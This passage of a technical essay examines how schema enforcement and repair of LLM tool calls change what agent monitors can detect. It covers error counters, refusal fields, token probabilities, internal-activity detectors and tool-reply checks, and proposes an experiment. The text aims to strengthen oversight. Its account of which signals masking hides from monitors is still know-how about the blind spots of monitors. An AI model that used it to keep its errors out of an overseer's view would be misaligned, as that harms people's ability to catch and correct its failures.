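An example in the guide to Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, has the opposite weakness. It sends a second model the faulty arguments, the schema and the instruction "Please fix the inputs", but not the user's request. That model could turn `dryrun` into `dry_run`, but if the amount were "all of it", it would probably guess a number, as a model under a mask would. Vercel also describes a way to ask again with the whole conversation.

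Both approaches depend on a validator detecting an error in the call. *One Readout, Many Repairs* (2026) starts from calls that run without errors but don't fulfil the user's request, and searches for a different sequence of calls that would. Its trials begin from the original state of the environment, which a real agent may be unable to return to if it has already deleted a folder.

### One model on many hosts

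Companies other than the developer often host open-weight models, and these hosts differ in how they handle malformed calls. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, sends the same 4,000 requests to many hosts and publishes the results. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* includes these figures for Kimi K2 0905 in November 2025. The last column uses the F1 score to compare each host's decisions on whether to call a tool with those of Moonshot AI's own service. Needless and missing calls both lower the score.

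| Host or software | Tool calls | Calls that fit their schema | Agreement on when to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | Baseline |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | At least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | At least 80% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 73.1% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer's account of trying to match Moonshot AI's results, explains much of the difference. Moonshot AI's service uses constrained decoding, in a component called the Enforcer, and vLLM had no equivalent for this model. On vLLM, the model sometimes called tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but were no longer available, such as `img_gen`. After several fixes, vLLM agreed with the official service on when to call a tool about as closely as the official service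 agreed with itself across repeated runs. Yet 318 of its 1,325 calls still failed validation.

If the model behaves similarly on Moonshot AI's servers, the Enforcer must be changing several hundred calls that would otherwise break their schemas. The verifier doesn't compare the contents of these calls with a correct answer, so a perfect validity score doesn't show whether the changed calls are right. For instance, a blocked call to `img_gen` could become a call to another tool that the user doesn't need.

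Groq may have reached 100% another way, by turning malformed calls into errors. The verifier counts only responses that end in a tool call, so this would raise Groq's score. In a thread on Groq's forum, *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, a user posted such an error, which included the model's raw text in a field called `failed_generation`. A Groq team member replied that the service had become more aggressive in detecting failed calls, that users could retry them, and that constrained decoding was on its way. Turning malformed calls into errors would fit Groq's low number of calls and low agreement score, but the published counts don't confirm that this happened.

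The vLLM account also shows why visible failures are useful. At first, only 218 calls succeeded, and the developer traced the problem to three faults in the software around the model. One left out the marker that opens the model's turn, another inserted a stray piece of code into the prompt, and the third made the parser discard usable calls because their ID numbers had an unexpected format. Moonshot AI built a later version of the verifier because users need to tell "model capability defects" from "engineering implementation deviations", according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. A mask that turned every malformed call into a valid one would have hidden some of this evidence without fixing the prompt.

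### What stays on record

Repair can preserve the original output and a count of errors, but only some current tools do this. For Pydantic's agent framework, *Retries* lists eight kinds of retry. Three ask the model to correct something and stay in the conversation, where a rejected tool call has the outcome `retried`. Two others list the failed attempts alongside the response the software finally accepted. The remaining three resend a request after problems such as a dropped connection and add nothing to the conversation.

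Vercel's toolkit normally sends a failed call back to the model in the next step, so the error stays in the conversation. Developers can instead supply a repair function, which Vercel recommends for avoiding extra steps that "pollute the message history". The toolkit validates the repaired call and returns it without marking it as repaired, so developers who want to count successful repairs have to record them inside the repair function. If the repair fails, the toolkit marks the call as invalid and attaches the error.

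Keeping errors out of the conversation can prevent further errors. The vLLM account describes how Kimi K2 copied malformed IDs from earlier messages into new calls. The system in *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) stops invalid calls before they run, so that error messages don't confuse the model's later reasoning. But software can hide an error from the model and still save it for the developer. In that system, the report on a rejected call includes any dropped fields, which would have revealed the lost `dryrun`.

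Some software makes only limited repairs to malformed calls. The R package described in aisdk's *repair_tool_call* (2026) corrects capitalization and naming style in tool names, for example changing `GetWeather` to `get_weather`. It sends calls it can't repair to an "invalid" tool, so the failure stays visible.

A mask prevents malformed output, so there is none to save, and the log would contain only a valid call. In the deletion example, a mask would probably work well, because after `dry` it would block `run` and permit `_run`. If the model had been about to write `preview`, it might switch to `dry_run`, or it might close the object without it and delete the files. A schema that requires `dry_run`, as OpenAI's strict mode does for every field, would at least force the model to write true or false.

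If a system saves both versions of each repaired call, its developer can compare a sample of them with the users' requests and count how many structural errors became correct calls. Most of these studies leave that question open. To learn the same about a mask, the developer would have to run the requests again without it. A monitor could also use the saved errors, although the strongest models may produce very few, since GPT-5.6 needed no repairs in Rani and Rossow's test.

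## What monitors can still see when every call is valid

A monitor is a program or model that watches an agent's outputs and flags, stops or logs suspect ones. One of its easiest checks is to count rejected calls and alert a person when an agent keeps breaking its schema. Enforcement leaves almost no rejected calls to count. How much that matters depends on what else the monitor can read and how informative those errors were.

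### What enforcement does to each signal

| What a monitor can read | Effect of enforcement |
|---|---|
| Schema errors and retries | Removes nearly all of them |
| Safety refusals and outputs that hit the length limit | Leaves them, but outside the call itself |
| Doubt in the visible reply | Blocks it if the grammar covers the whole reply |
| Doubt in hidden reasoning | Leaves it if the mask starts after the reasoning |
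| Token probabilities | Alters them if the software reports them after masking |
| The model's internal activity | Leaves it alone until the mask first changes a token |
| Errors and results from tools | Leaves them, and adds some from calls that would not have run |
| Changes to calendars, files and databases | Leaves them, and adds some from calls that would not have run |

A monitor may still get some of the lost warnings one step later, when the call runs. If a mask changes a transfer of "all of it" to a transfer of 5,000 and the account holds less than that, the bank rejects the transfer and the monitor sees an error.

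OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field called `refusal`. In its example response, that field contains an apology, while `finish_reason`, which gives the reason the output ended, has the ordinary value "stop". A monitor that reads only `finish_reason` would therefore miss the refusal. The sample code in OpenAI's current guide checks both fields before it uses the output.

Hitting the length limit can also be a sign of trouble. In *Length Finish Reason Error despite not exceeding completion limit*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer expected 100 to 250 tokens of structured output from GPT-4o mini but sometimes got a length error instead. This would fit a problem that a member of OpenAI's team described, in which the model opens an object and never closes it.

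Neither field records ordinary uncertainty. A model that can't determine which of two Leos the user means has neither refused nor run out of tokens. Its uncertainty can appear only if the grammar allows text before the call or the model reasons before the mask starts. Hidden reasoning can be very informative. When Barali and Paudel's Qwen model padded its lists, its reasoning usually included a statement that there were too few items.

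### One wrong city

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how much damage a single valid but wrong argument does. The agents used simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. A program worked out the correct calls and results from each request. It then checked which tools the agent had called and with which arguments, what had changed, and whether the values in the answer came from the right results.

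Each agent did every task twice, once normally and once with an altered tool call. In the altered run, the software intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong value that fitted the schema, such as Manchester instead of London, a date moved by 180 days or another patient's number. The agent then received the result of the altered call and carried on.

| Runs compared | Scored by | Pairs | Wrong without the swap | Wrong with the swap |
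|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Checking program | 1,085 | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| At least one call ran and none failed validation | Checking program | 376 | 26.3% | 71.0% |
| All | Three judge models | 1,085 | 67.2% | 69.7% |

The second row better shows what happens when a wrong call runs. The agents got 277 tasks in that group right without the swap, and they got 186 of those wrong with it. This is not a clean experimental comparison, though, because Gurram selected the group by what happened after the swap.

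The agents rarely recovered. Across all pairs, 286 tasks went from right to wrong, and in 157 of them the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. In another 39, the agent declined to answer, which a user would at least notice.

The seven models, which include GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4.1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, are old by now, and newer ones may recover more often. But an agent under a mask might find the error harder to notice. The tested agents had written "London" themselves, so a result for Manchester should have looked odd. If a mask had led the model to write "Manchester", the result would have matched the call.

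The judge models' verdicts showed an increase of only 2.5 points, which is within the statistical uncertainty. The judges compared the agent's answer with a reference text that described the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", but didn't give the right answer. A judge can't tell from such a text whether the temperature is right. Three human annotators worked from the same texts and had the same problem. Gurram examined 18 cases in which the annotators' majority verdict differed from the program's. The correct tool results supported the program's verdict in 16 of them and the annotators' in none. A judge model given the request, the calls and the results might do much better.

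### A monitor that counts errors

Gurram also tested a simple rule-based monitor that takes about seven microseconds per run. It withholds the agent's answer after the second schema or tool error, or if the answer contains a number that appears in none of the tools' results.

The error counter could not detect the swapped arguments, because a request for Manchester's weather runs as smoothly as one for London's. The counter fired on 3.2% of 374 runs with a swap and on 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one.

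The monitor might still have caught other failures. Any monitor that withholds answers will reduce the number of wrong ones that reach the user, so Gurram compared it with withholding answers at random. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number at random would have reduced it to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from choosing which answers to withhold.

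The error counter accounts for those points. Without the monitor, the agent gave wrong answers on 85% of the tasks that the counter stopped, compared with 56% of all tasks. The check for unsupported numbers did worse than chance, partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures.

However, these results rest on a crude scoring method that accepts an answer if it shares certain words with the reference text. Under the stricter checking program, the advantage disappeared. The monitor withheld 186 answers on tasks the program could check, and the agent had got 100 of those tasks wrong when it ran without the monitor. A random selection of 186 tasks would be expected to include 130 that the agent got wrong. Part of the shortfall is noise, since two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini received different marks on about 15% of tasks.

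The stricter scores cover the whole monitor, so they don't show whether the error counter alone would still have beaten chance. On three open-weight models, the monitor's choices were no better than random even under the crude scoring. Gurram has withdrawn an earlier claim that the monitor reduced hallucination on every model that called tools, because the reduction reflected how many answers the monitor withheld.

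### When the agent could see the schemas

Many of the schema errors came from how Gurram set up the agents. The prompt gave the tools' names and descriptions but not their schemas, so an agent might write `duration` where the tool expected `duration_minutes`. When the prompt included the schemas, GPT-4o-mini's malformed calls largely disappeared and the error counter fired on only 2.7% of runs. The monitor then did worse than random, this time measured against a judge model's grades.

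Although the monitor had lost its main signal, the agent gave far fewer wrong answers. In a rerun with the schemas in the prompt, its accuracy under the strict program rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

A schema error can cause a failure or be a symptom of one. If an agent fails only because its malformed call never runs, enforcing the schema prevents the failure. If the agent breaks the schema because it has misunderstood the request, enforcement may remove the error that would have warned a monitor without correcting the misunderstanding. GPT-4o-mini's improvement suggests that many of its schema errors caused its failures, in which case a monitor would lose little useful information without those errors.

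Malformed calls even protected GPT-4o-mini from the swapped arguments. The swap raised its error rate by only 2.9 points, mainly because no call ran in 95 of the 175 runs with a swap. But the model already got 66.9% of those tasks wrong without a swap, so the protection was of little use.

The comparison gives only a rough idea of what enforcement would do to this monitor, because showing an agent the schemas differs from enforcing them. A mask would also have replaced `duration` with a permitted name, but without giving the agent any information about what the field was for.

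Gurram suggests checking the arguments against the request instead, for example by looking for the city or patient that the user named. Enforcement doesn't interfere with this check. In a replay of old runs, the check separated the swapped calls from the normal ones, though partly because the swaps replaced the kind of value it looks for. It would have more trouble with a date that the request gives only indirectly, such as "the Thursday after next".

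### Doubt in the probabilities

Token probabilities can reveal uncertainty about calls that parse correctly. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, using eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters and single-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They excluded the 3.4% of outputs that could not be parsed, because those calls can't run and so can't do harm.

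One simple score worked at least as well as more elaborate methods. It takes the negative logarithm of each token's probability and adds up the results:

*u* = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ).

The less likely a token is, the more it adds to the score, and a token with a probability of 1 adds nothing. In a random pair of one wrong and one correct call, the wrong call had the higher score about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 78% when Ye and colleagues included needless calls on requests that no tool fitted, so the score can also help detect failures to abstain.

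A monitor based on this score would still make many mistakes. On requests that required several calls and a choice of tools, withholding the 30% of calls with the highest uncertainty raised the accuracy of the rest from 79% to 86%. These accuracies come from a version of the score that counts only the tokens that decide a tool, an argument or a value. At these rates, for every 100 calls, the monitor would stop about 11 wrong calls and 19 correct ones, and let about 10 wrong calls run. Withholding 30 calls at random would stop only about six wrong ones.

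The uncertainty is usually limited to a few tokens, and the average token had a probability of 0.97. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B added `year=1882` to a call for a sculpture's market value, although the tool takes only the sculpture and the artist. The model had given `year` a relatively low probability. A mask that enforced the schema would have blocked that argument, removing both the error and the sign of uncertainty.

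A mask can also hide the model's low confidence in a call that is still wrong. In the earlier example with the first tokens "a" and "b", the model gave permitted text a probability of only one sixth after "b", and the mask raised this to 1. A monitor can see that this step was unlikely if the software reports probabilities from before masking, but the step looks certain if the software reports them from after masking.

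*When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026), a study of a system that recommends web services, found this effect in practice. Constrained decoding consistently lowered the entropy of the token probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread, so the model looked more certain. Masking can also raise entropy at a single step. If a model gives a forbidden token 90% and two permitted tokens 5% each, masking the forbidden token leaves the permitted ones at 50% each.

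Some of the model's doubt still shows in its token probabilities. When Reddy and colleagues generated long outputs under a mask, the typical token probability fell from 0.8 at the start to 0.35 later on. It stayed higher when the model wrote an unconstrained draft first, which also made its answers more accurate. This fits the idea that low probabilities are a warning, but the result compares two methods rather than right and wrong answers within one method.

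Developers may not know which kind of probability they are getting. According to the guide to vLLM's current engine, the default "raw" mode reports values from before adjustments such as temperature, and the "processed" mode reports values from after them. The grammar mask is a separate step in which vLLM's code overwrites the scores of blocked tokens. If this happens before the software computes the probabilities, even the "raw" values are masked. AWS says its version of vLLM for its own chips similarly blocks invalid tokens just before it picks the next one.

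A developer can test this by looking at a position where the schema permits only one token. If the reported probability there is always exactly 1, the values were computed after the mask was applied. If it varies, they were computed before, and a monitor can use them. The monitor would need the unmasked probabilities of all the permitted tokens to recover the allowed mass, which Janghoon Lee found to be a poor alarm on its own.

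Users of the strongest models often can't use either kind, because providers tend not to disclose token probabilities. They can instead run the same request several times, even with a mask, and check whether the calls agree. Ye and colleagues found that ten samples gave no clear advantage over a single output with its probabilities.

A company that runs its own model can also read the model's internal activity. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) describes a small classifier that reads the model's final layer while the model writes a call. If the classifier flags the call, the software can block it, ask the user or have the model try again, all before the tool runs. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) looks for signs of invalid and needless calls in six open-weight models.

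Such detectors might recover some of the information that a mask removes from the text. The model computes its internal state before the mask blocks any tokens, so a detector trained on invalid calls might still fire when the model was about to write one. But once the mask has forced a different token, the model continues from text it would not have written, so a detector trained on unconstrained outputs may work less well.

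### Checking what the tools send back

Even when every call is valid, monitors can also look for evidence of errors in the tools' replies. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built a program that checks each reply against rules learned from normal runs. The rules might require that a price is above zero, that an end date doesn't come before a start date, or that a reply repeats the value the call asked for. If a reply breaks a rule, the program never blocks an action but adds a note that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could try.

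Researchers tested the monitor by corrupting tool replies without making them look like errors. Across four models and 80 tasks, the agents completed 10.9% of the tasks without the monitor and 28.1% with it. In a separate check on difficult tasks, the monitor flagged 79.6% of the faulty replies and 1.39% of the normal ones. The gain seems to have come from the list of other tools, because a note without the list did no better than no note.

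The monitor was much weaker against faults its rules were not written to catch. When Panthi and Abdelfattah used faults based on real incidents, it caught about 46%. In one breakdown, it caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 faults inside plausible text. Checking whether the agent finishes the task would not reliably catch the faults the monitor misses. Corrupted values spread in roughly one in five of the episodes where they could be traced, and about two thirds of those episodes still passed the benchmark's test.

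This kind of monitor is meant to detect bad replies to good calls, but a wrong call that is valid usually gets a good reply. If the user asks about the weather in London and the agent requests and receives the weather in Manchester, the reply fits the call and breaks no rule. Leo's three-hour meeting would pass for the same reason. To catch these errors, a monitor has to compare the call or its result with the user's request.

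### The missing on-and-off test

No published study seems to have run the same monitor on the same agent with and without enforcement. This comparison would show directly whether enforcement makes an agent's failures harder to catch, and existing work could guide its design.

The agent would do the same tasks with and without a mask, using identical prompts that include the tool schemas. The experimenters would repeat the unmasked runs to measure chance variation. Without the mask, a validator would reject malformed calls and return the error to the agent. The tools should be simulated, as Gurram's were, so that a program can check the final result and no real files or money are at risk. Some requests should lack necessary information or fit none of the tools, because enforcement can do the most damage in those cases.

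The experimenters should test several monitors, including an error counter, a probability score, a comparison of arguments with the request, and a model that reads the whole log. Each monitor would need a separate threshold for each condition, since a threshold that works on unmasked probabilities may be useless on masked ones. The monitors should also interrupt equally often in both conditions, or the condition with more interruptions would look better for that reason alone.

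Detection rates alone would be misleading. Suppose an agent gets 200 of 1,000 tasks wrong without enforcement, and the monitor catches 80 of them. With enforcement, the agent gets 110 wrong and the monitor catches 10. The detection rate falls from 40% to 9%, but the number of undetected wrong results also falls, from 120 to 100. If the agent instead got 150 tasks wrong with enforcement and the monitor still caught 10, the number undetected would rise to 140. The main measure should therefore be the number of wrong results that no monitor flags, along with the number of correct ones that monitors stop.

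Pairing the runs would also show whether schema errors are mostly formatting problems or signs that the agent is having trouble with the request. The experimenters could take the tasks on which the agent broke the schema without a mask and measure how often it fails them with one. If it fails them about as often as other tasks, the errors were mostly formatting problems and the monitor has lost little. If it fails them much more often, enforcement has hidden a useful warning.

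In the masked runs, the software could also record every step at which the mask blocked the model's first choice. Running the monitor with and without this record would show whether developers can enforce the schema and still keep the warning.

The test would need many tasks for the strongest models. Rani and Rossow's three models returned malformed records in at most 2.8% of cases, so at that rate the mask would have something to change in no more than 280 of 10,000 tasks. Unfamiliar tools and ambiguous requests would produce more such cases, but the results would then apply less to everyday use.
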